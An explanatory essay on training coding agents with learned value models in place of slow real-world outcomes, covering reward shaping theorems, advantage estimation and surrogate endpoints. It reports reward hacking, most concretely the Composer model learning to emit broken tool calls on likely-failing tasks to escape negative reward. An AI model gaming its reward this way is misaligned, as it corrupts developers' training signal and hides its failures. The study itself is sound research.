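# Learned value models as stand-ins for unresolved real-world outcomes

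## Grading an action before its outcome is known

A value model, or critic, is a machine-learning model that predicts how a situation or an action will eventually turn out. Developers of AI systems use these predictions when the real result arrives too late to train on. Suppose the developers of a coding agent, an AI system that edits software on a user's behalf, care whether a change it submits today will still be in use in six months. They have records of older changes, the situations in which an agent or a person made them, and what became of them. A value model fitted to those records can immediately estimate the chance that today's change will still be in use, say 70%, and the developers can train the agent to make changes that get high estimates.

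The usual alternative is a judge. A human reviewer or a second language model reads the change and scores it, and training pushes the agent toward high scores. But a change that looks clean and hides a defect earns the same score as one that is clean. People who distrust judges prefer outcomes because a program that breaks in month four does so regardless of the reviewer's opinion. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) argue that a model judge only re-evaluates what the system under training could already see, so the judge's biases pass into the reward, whereas an event that has since happened provides new evidence. They trained a language model to forecast news events from articles published before a cutoff date. The model stated a probability p and received a reward of log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not.

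Developers can grade a new forecast of a past election against the recorded result, because the forecast does not affect the election. They cannot grade a new code change this way, because no archive records what would have happened if someone had submitted it. To grade a new action like this, they must either wait for its outcome or predict it.

### What waiting costs

Outcome labels are scarce. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 151,837 segments of real work with a coding agent, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared itself finished. Only 6% had a label for whether the project merged (accepted) the resulting pull request, the package of proposed changes that a maintainer reviews, and only 4% had one for "code survival", the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged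 version. Code survival in this sense is known on the day of the merge, but labeling the outcome six months later would require someone to keep monitoring the repository.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. When each pull request counted equally, later commits had changed or deleted 34.5% of human lines, 24.1% of lines from assistants that a developer supervises, and 38.0% of lines from the autonomous agent Devin. Half of the modified lines had changed within about 40 days. The lines still untouched had been followed for a median of 218 days, and waiting was the only way to learn that they would last that long. Even then, a change to a line doesn't necessarily mean the line was faulty, because developers often change code to build on it. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits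 that modified agent code, and improvements or new features made up 38.3%.

Labels also become outdated. Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users and can ship a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they work this quickly to keep the model being trained the same as the one that produced the data, because older data make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Composer's users typically react within an hour, but a label that took six months to arrive could describe a model more than 800 versions old.

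It is also hard to assign credit to individual actions, because a verdict on a change covers everything the agent did to produce it, including the files it read, the design it chose and the tests it skipped. *RELACE* (2026) points out that GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task, gives every action in an attempt the same credit when it has only the final outcome. A good design decision in a failed attempt is therefore penalized as if it were a mistake.

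One way to grade an action before its outcome is known is to reward something measurable today, which statisticians call a surrogate for the later outcome. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested a version of this in a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days. Optimizing a score for restocking single items raised the daily score but lowered the 90-day profit, because delivery fees, aging stock and a shared pool of cash link each morning's orders to the next. A value model is a more ambitious stand-in because it tries to predict the later outcome itself.

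### Policy, return, value, advantage

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards, supplies the vocabulary. A *policy* π is the rule by which the system chooses actions: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Here the state is the task together with the code and everything the agent has done so far. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

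Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value function* gives the return to expect from a state if the system goes on following its policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Lecture slides from Stanford (2018) reduce this to "Value = mean return". The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from state s after taking action a, the quantity that a critic traditionally estimates, according to *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025). Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*:

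A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the running example, the simplest reward is 0 at every step, except for a 1 at six months if the change is still in use. With γ = 1, the return is 1 or 0, and the value is the probability that it will be 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. The confusion matters here because it means treating an expectation about the six-month outcome as the outcome itself.

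The advantage matters because a state can be promising for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose changes to a certain file survive 80% of the time. A change with a 70% chance of surviving then has an advantage of −0.1, and training should discourage it even though it will probably survive. Data from Rahman and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. They tried to predict at merge time whether a file containing agent code would later be modified. A model given the code had an AUC of 0.70, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen modified file above a randomly chosen unmodified one (0.5 is chance). A baseline given only the file's size and recent changes scored 0.78. A value model could therefore predict outcomes fairly well by recognizing files that rarely change, while providing almost no information about how the agent could write better code.

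### Fitting a value model to resolved histories

The direct method, which textbooks call the Monte Carlo method, is regression on final outcomes. For every state s in every resolved history, the developers adjust the model to move its prediction V(s) closer to the return G that followed, typically by minimizing the squared error (V(s) − G)². Under squared error, the best constant prediction for a group of similar states is their average outcome.

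Suppose the record holds eight old changes, all of which reached state B, "merged and in use after one month". Six were still in use at six months, so V(B) = 6/8 = 0.75. The record includes an earlier state A, "submitted without tests", for only one of the eight, and that change was no longer in use at six months. Regression on outcomes therefore gives V(A) = 0/1 = 0.

*Bootstrapping* uses the model's own prediction for the next state in place of the rewards not yet observed. The simplest rule, as the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives it, is

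V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the state that followed, r the reward on the way there, and α a step size. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Let V(A) start at 0.5, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. State A led to state B with no reward in between, so the first update moves V(A) to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625, the second to 0.6875, and further passes bring it to 0.75.

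From the same eight records, regression therefore gives a change without tests no chance, and bootstrapping gives it a 75% chance. Machado shows the same two answers, 0 and ¾, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning, and explains that regression minimizes the squared error on the records, while bootstrapping finds the values that would be exactly right for the Markov process most likely to have produced them. In a Markov process, the future depends only on the present state, not on the path to it. An estimate of 0 is far too low if the one removal was bad luck, but 0.75 is far too high if missing tests do harm that surfaces only in month four, because the state "in use after one month" doesn't capture that harm.

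Bootstrapping is useful for slow outcomes because a change that moved from state A to state B this morning can already inform the value of A. But the model then learns partly from its own predictions. An error in V(B) passes into V(A), and nothing corrects it until a real outcome reaches B.

### Aid, selector, or whole reward

What developers then do with the fitted model varies a good deal, and the risk varies with it.

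A learned value model can help grade actions before the real outcome arrives. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on partial histories, each paired with the final result, to predict after each step the probability p that the agent will eventually succeed. An action earns credit for the change in prediction that it brings, pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, plus a weighted share of the changes that follow. At the end of the task, the observed result replaces the prediction. For example, if the critic predicts 0.5 at the start of a three-step task, 0.8 after one step and 0.9 after two, and the agent then fails (a result of 0), the differences are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.9. They sum to −0.5, which is the result minus the opening prediction, and this total would be the same whatever the intermediate predictions were. Adding such differences to an existing reward is closely related to reward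 shaping, for which theorems specify when the agent's goal stays the same.

The critic can still distribute the credit badly. Liu and colleagues tested a standard critic by sampling alternative actions from the same point in a task and playing each one out several times to see which did better. In a text-based household simulation and a simulated web shop, the critic ranked actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the task, eventually approaching chance. Liu and colleagues then weighted the success credit by the critic's measured reliability, so that training falls back on the ordinary return when the critic is unreliable. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) instead spends extra computation on playing tasks out from the points where a real result should most reduce the critic's error. Both remedies need outcomes that come quickly and can be reproduced on demand,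 which rules out outcomes that take six months.

A value model can also choose among an agent's outputs. The agent writes eight versions of a change, the model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues used their critic this way. Because selection does not change the policy, the worst a scoring error can do is give the user the worst of eight versions that the agent would have written anyway.

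Finally, the prediction can be the whole reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught chatbots to give answers people prefer, works this way. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, a model fitted to human comparisons replaces the environment that would normally return rewards. If a value model fills that role in the three-step example, no observed failure replaces the last prediction. If the critic still gives the finished change 0.9, the differences are +0.3, +0.1 and 0, so a change that will fail receives a total reward of +0.4. Training then makes such changes more common. Wang and colleagues also propose their critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but warn that relying on its score as the only measure of quality could lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behavior its designers did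 not want.

### The judge problem

Training by evaluation is only as good as the evaluator, and an evaluator can err or be misled. This judge problem was the reason for wanting to use outcomes instead. Does a value model remove the judge, or does it replace a human judge with a learned one?

When it grades a change, the model is much like a judge. It takes as input the same change a reviewer would read, and it has no more information about the next six months than the reviewer has. Turtel and colleagues distinguish rewards that bring in new evidence from rewards that reinterpret existing evidence. A value model's score for a new change is the second kind, because the outcome evidence in its training data all concerns other changes.

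The value model has learned from which changes lasted, whereas a reviewer relies on taste and experience that nobody has scored. The model's errors are also measurable. If it gives each of a hundred changes a 70% chance of being in use six months later, and only forty are, the developers know that it is overconfident and can refit it. But an agent trained to score well with the model will start to write changes unlike those in the model's training data, and the model's accuracy on old changes is weak evidence that it will grade the new ones correctly. If this training goes far enough, it leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the true outcome has stopped improving.

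Real outcomes also pass through human judgment before they reach a training run. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 analyses of nearly the same code, which varied choices such as what counts as a modification and whether to treat lines in one repository as independent. Code from supervised agents compared well with human code in almost all of them. Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines in one repository changing together. At Cursor, the developers had discarded every example containing an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues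 fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The users' reactions were real, but the step that turned them into a reward introduced an error, and a value model adds another such step.

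## Theorems on when a learned value leaves the goal unchanged

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may act at random for a long time before it receives any reward. Developers therefore often add rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it received reward during the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

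The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) work through a small version of the problem. A bicycle moves along a short row of positions, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal at the end of the row. A designer adds 3 to the reward for every move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so a round trip gives 1, and a bicycle that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that rides to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, a round trip gives −2, as it did before the shaping.

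A value model can cause the same problem. If developers reward a coding agent with the critic's current score after every step, an agent in a state with a score of 0.8 receives another 0.8 for each step it stays there, so it gains by delaying the end of the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with rewarding the improvement in the score from one state to the next. If γ = 1, an agent that stays in the same state receives no improvement reward.

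### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this repair. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, as a value model does. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the developers add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Under standard conditions, every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for any potential function, including one whose numbers are badly wrong.

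The proof rests on a cancellation. In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

to the return. The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It leaves

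shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it starts in s₀ whatever it does. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks toward zero as the episode grows longer if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the last state has zero potential. In either case the shaping changes every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

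The same result holds for individual actions. Klassen gives it as

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the action value under the original reward and Q′ the action value under the shaped one. All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The identity applies to every policy, not just the optimal one, which means that a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it. This is useful because real training rarely finds the exact optimum.

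Although any potential preserves the goal, some help the agent much more than others. If Φ is the optimal value function V*, which gives the expected return from each state under the best possible policy, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one. The agent can then find the best policy by looking one step ahead. For this reason Klassen suggests approximating V* when choosing a potential. In one of the paper's test problems, an agent crossing a grid receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the steps still needed, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. A value model fitted to resolved histories is the same kind of estimate, but learned.

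### Necessary for whom

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential form, then for some combination of transition probabilities and ordinary rewards, adding F makes the agent prefer a policy that is not optimal for the original task. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who makes no assumptions about rewards and transitions can be sure of preserving the optimal policy only by using shaping equivalent to the potential form.

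The converse still allows other forms of shaping to be harmless in some environments. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and a developer adds 0.1 to the reward for one of them. No potential function could produce that bonus, since the states before and after are the same for both actions. The bonus leaves the ranking unchanged if the other action is better by 0.2, but reverses it if the other action is better by only 0.05. A developer who knows this gap can choose a safe bonus, but doesn't know it when the outcome takes six months.

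*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the transformations of a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment allows shaping rewards that leave the optimal policies unchanged but are not differences of potentials in the sense used by earlier methods. Its method starts from an arbitrary bonus and uses two critics, one for the real reward and one for the bonus. If the bonus would encourage an action that the real-reward critic rates as worse than the current policy, the method reduces the bonus. If the bonus would discourage an action that this critic rates as at least as good as the current policy, the method raises it.

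This flexibility has a drawback for slow outcomes, because the correction by Forbes and colleagues requires good estimates of the real reward. Their proof begins with exact values and then allows for a bounded error. Doubt about the critic's estimate of the six-month outcome therefore makes the correction doubtful too. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, preserves the goal however inaccurate Φ is.

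### Potentials as first guesses

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation of why a bad potential does no lasting harm. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each action and revise it after each step. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each initial estimate. Given the same experience, the two learners revise their estimates identically.

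Suppose a state with potential 0.5 leads to a state with potential 0.8, with γ = 1 and no ordinary reward. The shaped learner, whose initial estimates are all zero, receives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so its estimate is off by 0.3. The unshaped learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the action and 0.8 for what follows, so its estimate is also off by 0.3. Wiewiora shows by induction that the errors stay equal at every later step. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as the choice depends only on differences between the estimates for a state. This is true of most common rules, such as taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally trying a random one.

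A value model used as a potential therefore serves as an initial estimate that learning from real rewards gradually corrects, but correcting a poor estimate can take a very long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a distant goal, if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, the growth stays polynomial if the estimates start too high.

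Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the true V* as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial value shared by all its Q estimates. With an initial value of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With 0 it converged quickly, though its performance took longer to settle than with 0.01. The agent had to try every action, possibly several times, before it could recognize the good one if the initial value was too high, and it could keep repeating a poor action it tried early if the value was too low.

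Both papers concern the speed of convergence, which matters more when outcomes are slow because an agent needs observed rewards to overwrite its first guess. An agent can correct a bad potential within an afternoon if its rewards arrive after 500 simulated steps, but if they take six months, it acts on its first guess for at least that long.

### Potentials that change during training

In practice, developers refit a value model as new outcomes come in, so the potential of a given state changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, noted that the existing proofs assumed it did not. They extended the guarantee to changing potentials by attaching a time to each one:

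F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential in force when the agent arrived at s, and Φₜ₊₁ the one when it arrived at s′. The value added to the return when the agent enters a state is then the same value subtracted when it leaves, so the sum still telescopes. Suppose instead that the agent enters a state with potential 0.8, the developers refit the model so that the potential drops to 0.6, and only 0.6 is subtracted when the agent leaves. With γ = 1, the return keeps a surplus of 0.2 that has nothing to do with the outcome.

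When the potential depends on the action as well as the state, subtracting Φ(s, a) changes the actions' values by different amounts and can change their ranking, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies an error of this kind in a published method that learned such a potential from an adviser's rewards during training. The method's developers had argued that starting the potential at zero made the correction unnecessary. The paper shows that the agent must correct for the current potential, because the initial one matters only for the first action.

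Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The published method failed to find the optimal policy, even with more random exploration, and the corrected method found it. But when the adviser rewarded moves toward the goal, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no adviser. The potential kept changing, so the amount the agent added back no longer matched the amounts that had shaped its earlier rewards, and this mismatch discouraged the moves the adviser had recommended. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead lets the advice influence the choice of actions early in training, then reduces that influence to zero. In their small test problems, this sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the optimal policy when it was bad.

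### Where the episode stops

The telescoping sum leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return. In the cases so far, this term has either approached zero or been zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where it does neither. An agent can end an episode in state g₁, which pays nothing, or in state g₂, which pays 100. The potential is 1,000 for g₁ and 10 for g₂. The shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering g₁ and 100 + 10γ for entering g₂, so the agent prefers the worthless state g₁ whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

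Grześ solves this problem by setting Φ(sₙ) = 0 for the state in which an episode stops, so that the final shaping reward subtracts the potential the agent had built up. Leaving out the final shaping reward doesn't work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the return. The rule applies wherever an episode stops, including when it reaches a step limit. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

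Step limits matter for this theory when outcomes are slow. Suppose a coding agent starts from a state with Φ(s₀) = 0.5 and can submit change A or change B. The value model gives A an 80% chance of still being in use after six months and B a 60% chance. The true chances are 50% and 70%. Let γ = 1, and let the only ordinary reward be 1, received at six months if the change is still in use.

| | Change A | Change B |
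|---|---|---|
| Value model's prediction | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| True chance of success | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Shaping reward on submission (prediction − 0.5) | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Average reward when the outcome arrives (true chance − prediction) | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| **Total if the outcome arrives** | **0.0** | **0.2** |
| **Total if training stops at submission** | **0.3** | **0.1** |

If the outcome arrives, the terminal potential is zero and B has the higher return, 0.2 to 0.0. This gap equals the gap in the true chances, so the predictions don't affect it. If training stops at submission and the last state keeps its potential, A has the higher return, 0.3 to 0.1. The reward still has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but no ordinary reward has arrived, so the return is Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The policy that maximizes this return is the one that reaches the states the value model rates highest, which makes the value model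 the goal in place of the real outcome.

Setting the potential to zero at submission, as Grześ's rule requires, restores the guarantee, but it makes the shaping reward 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for both A and B. The theorem holds because every policy is equally good in an episode that ends before any reward can arrive. Developers who stop early therefore have to choose between a signal that doesn't distinguish the two changes and one that depends entirely on the value model. That dependence would be harmless if the model's predictions were exactly right, since A would get 0.5 and B 0.7. It causes harm here because the model's errors, +0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, differ by 0.4, which is more than the true gap of 0.2.

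The incentive to submit the better change rises linearly with the share of outcomes that reach training. Suppose that a share c of the episodes stops at submission, regardless of how the change would have turned out. The average total is then 0.3c for A and 0.2 − 0.1c for B. The two are equal at c = 0.5, so in this example the agent learns to submit B, the better change, only if more than half of the outcomes reach training.

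### Optimizing only the next step

The guarantee can also fail when episodes run to the end, if training credits each action only with the reward that immediately follows it. The choice between A and B then has the same totals as with a cut-off after one step, +0.3 for A and +0.1 for B. The −0.3 that would have offset A's advantage arrives six months later, so it does not count against the decision to submit A. With n = 1 in the telescoping formula, the agent maximizes its immediate reward plus γΦ(s₁), so when the immediate reward is zero, it again maximizes the value model.

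The γ in the shaping reward has to match the discount factor the agent applies to future rewards. For an agent that cares only about the next reward, γ is zero. The potential-based shaping that preserves its goal is then 0 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = −Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so any shaping reward that helps the agent choose must also change its goal. Some developers accept this change. MONA, for example, is a training method that deliberately keeps optimization short-sighted and relies on an overseer's approval in place of later consequences.

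### The critic as a baseline

Reinforcement learning most often uses a critic alongside the observed outcome rather than in place of it. In policy-gradient training, developers run the agent, observe the return G, and adjust the probability of each action it took in proportion to G minus a baseline. The baseline is usually the critic's prediction V(s) of the return from the state s in which the agent acted. An action becomes more likely if the return was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse.

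The baseline can be wrong without changing the average direction of training. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between A and B, which have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.7. An accurate baseline of 0.6 gives A an average score of −0.1 and B an average of +0.1. A baseline of 0.9 makes both averages negative, at −0.4 and −0.2. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so the average update depends only on the difference between the scores, which is still 0.2 in favor of B. Like Φ(s₀) in the telescoping sum, the baseline is the same for every action. A good baseline also makes training less noisy.

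Subtracting a baseline requires G, however, so the developers still have to wait. Generalized advantage estimation makes it possible to rely on the critic to a chosen degree. It builds on the temporal-difference error from bootstrapping, written δₜ for the step at time t, which is also the shaped reward with V as the potential. The estimated advantage of the action at time t is

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

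where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel and, if the terminal value is zero, the estimate is G − V(sₜ). The critic then serves only as a baseline. With λ = 0, the estimate is δₜ alone, and the critic's prediction for the next state replaces everything that happens later. Intermediate values reduce the influence of later rewards and of the corrections they bring.

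In the example, suppose the outcome arrives one step after submission. The estimate then averages 0.3 − 0.3λ for A and 0.1 + 0.1λ for B, so B ranks higher only if λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.95, A gets 0.015 and B gets 0.195. With longer delays, the weight on the correction is λ raised to the number of steps between the action and the outcome. If 20 steps separate them and the predictions stay constant in the meantime, the weight falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A then gets 0.19 and B gets 0.14, so training favors the worse change even though every outcome arrives. The ranking flips once the delay reaches 14 steps.

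This bias shrinks if the developers keep refitting the critic to the outcomes. Its predictions for A and B then move toward 0.5 and 0.7, and the estimates become correct for any λ. If the developers freeze the critic, its predictions don't improve. Setting λ to 1 doesn't remove the bias if training stops before the outcome arrives, because λ only controls how much the critic replaces rewards that training observes. The estimate still contains V at the cut-off in place of the missing reward.

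### What shaping did in experiments

Experiments mostly confirm that potential-based shaping leaves the goal unchanged, but its effect on training speed is less consistent. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converted exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, into a potential-based form. In two small grid environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

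The same conversion failed in a harder environment when Forbes and colleagues tried it in 2025 on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus to find them consistently. The agent never scored a point. The conversion adds bonuses throughout an episode of n steps and subtracts them all on the last step. Because of discounting, it must subtract more than it added, by a factor of 1/γⁿ⁻¹, which is about 23,000 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps. The final penalty became so large that it prevented further learning. A variant that subtracts each bonus after one step did better but still scored below the unmodified bonus. Fading the bonus out, as Behboudian and colleagues had proposed for advice, worked well at first, but performance fell as the bonus approached zero. A version of the two-critic correction scored highest.

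These bonuses are not value models, and the explosion would not occur with a critic that predicts a probability. In the standard form, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and because a probability is at most 1, the last step never subtracts more than 1. The experiment does show that an agent can have the right goal in theory and still learn nothing, because the theorem is about which policy is best, not whether training will find it.

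*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) is a closer parallel to a learned critic. Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button, opening a window and opening a microwave. The ordinary reward was 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. During training, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compared pairs of camera images and chose the one closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko fitted a scoring model to these choices and used it as the potential, capping its values at 0.9 and setting them to zero in terminal states.

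They compared this with three alternatives: the ordinary reward alone, a detailed reward that people designed using the objects' exact positions, and the ordinary reward plus a learned score added directly rather than in potential form. They trained each configuration five times. Many runs with the ordinary reward alone never reached the goal by chance and so learned nothing. The learned potential sped up learning on all five main tasks. On the button task it also beat the human-designed reward, which could itself lead to suboptimal policies. Learning was slower and less reliable in the more complex kitchen environment than on the simpler tabletop tasks.

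The comparison with the direct score is the most relevant to value models. Using the score directly as a reward helped about as much as using it as a potential on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the other three. One of those was turning on a stove burner, for which the vision-language model had chosen the right image in 70% of test comparisons. At that accuracy, the score helped the agent learn when used as a potential but hindered it when used as a reward.

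On two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model's choices were no better than chance, and it strongly tended to pick whichever image came second. The potential still gave slightly better results than the ordinary reward, while the direct score could give worse ones. To study accuracy on its own, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate, and ran each setting 20 times on the door task. The agent generally learned faster when accuracy was higher, with clear gains from 60% upward. When every answer was wrong, the agent at first did worse than with the ordinary reward alone, but it still learned the task and eventually did better than that baseline. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made the agent explore more.

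The agent could recover from a potential that was wrong about everything because the simulator checked the object's position at every step and gave the true reward within the same episode. A coding agent whose training ends at submission gets no such correction, and with an equally wrong potential it would learn to do the opposite of what its developers want.

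## Conditions under which a prediction can replace the outcome

When training stops at submission, no real outcome cancels the value model's errors, so the prediction must be good enough to stand in for the outcome. Medical statisticians have long faced this problem. A trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers prefer to compare treatments by something they can measure early, such as tumor size or blood pressure. Statisticians have worked out when such a surrogate leads to the right conclusion about which treatment is better.

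### Prentice's criterion

It isn't enough for a surrogate to correlate with the later outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate must capture everything that the treatment does to the outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, the criterion is

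P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Prentice required that once we know a patient's surrogate, also knowing their treatment does not change our prediction of the outcome. He stated this condition for the death rate at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to that moment. He also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome.

His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers might judge a screening program by how many women are diagnosed with advanced cancer, instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, the screened and the unscreened die at the same rate.

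A developer who compares two coding agents by whether their changes get merged faces a similar difficulty. The criterion requires merged changes from both agents to be equally likely to still be in use after six months. It fails if reviewers tend to miss defects in one agent's changes.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a value model that correctly compares changes by human developers may be wrong about changes by an agent. Training adds to this problem because it keeps producing new versions of the agent.

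### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures a treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) therefore combine several early measurements, called surrogates, into a prediction of that outcome. Their method uses two datasets. The historical records contain background characteristics X, surrogates S and the final outcome Y, but not the treatment. The new experiment contains X, S and the treatment W, but Y is not yet known.

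The researchers first use the records to fit the expected outcome for each combination of surrogates and characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This function is the surrogate index. They then apply it to every person in the new experiment, which gives each one a predicted outcome Ŷ = μ(S, X). Finally, they compare the two arms of the experiment:

estimated effect = average Ŷ in the treated arm − average Ŷ in the control arm

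Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training program in California. They fitted the index on 13,725 people at three sites, using the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt to predict employment over nine years. They then applied it to a randomized trial at a fourth site, Riverside. Using the index, the program's estimated effect on employment was 6.1 percentage points, and the measured nine-year effect was 6.4. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gives an estimate of 11.7 points.

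A value model fitted to histories with known outcomes is a surrogate index. The surrogates are the inputs the model uses to evaluate a change, such as the code and test results, and the background characteristics describe the task and repository. The treatment is any difference in how the agent works. Reinforcement learning repeatedly compares treatments, since it makes an action more likely when its predicted outcome is better than those of the alternatives.

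### What the three assumptions require

The estimated effect equals the true average effect under three assumptions. The notation A ⊥ B | C means that once we know C, also knowing A does not help us predict B any better.

*Unconfoundedness* concerns the new experiment:

W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X

Here Y(1) and S(1) are the outcome and surrogates that a case would have with the treatment, and Y(0) and S(0) are those it would have without the treatment. Among cases with the same characteristics, the treatment must not go preferentially to those that would have done better anyway. Random assignment ensures this. Developers of AI agents can meet this condition easily, because they can assign tasks at random or have the agent attempt the same task with and without the treatment.

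*Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion with background characteristics added:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

*Comparability* connects the experiment to the records. With P for the dataset a case comes from, it requires

P ⊥ Y | S, X

A change with given surrogates and characteristics must have the same chance of lasting whether it comes from the old records or the new agent. Athey and colleagues also require coverage, meaning that every combination of surrogates and characteristics that occurs in the experiment must also be possible in the records. Otherwise the model has to extrapolate.

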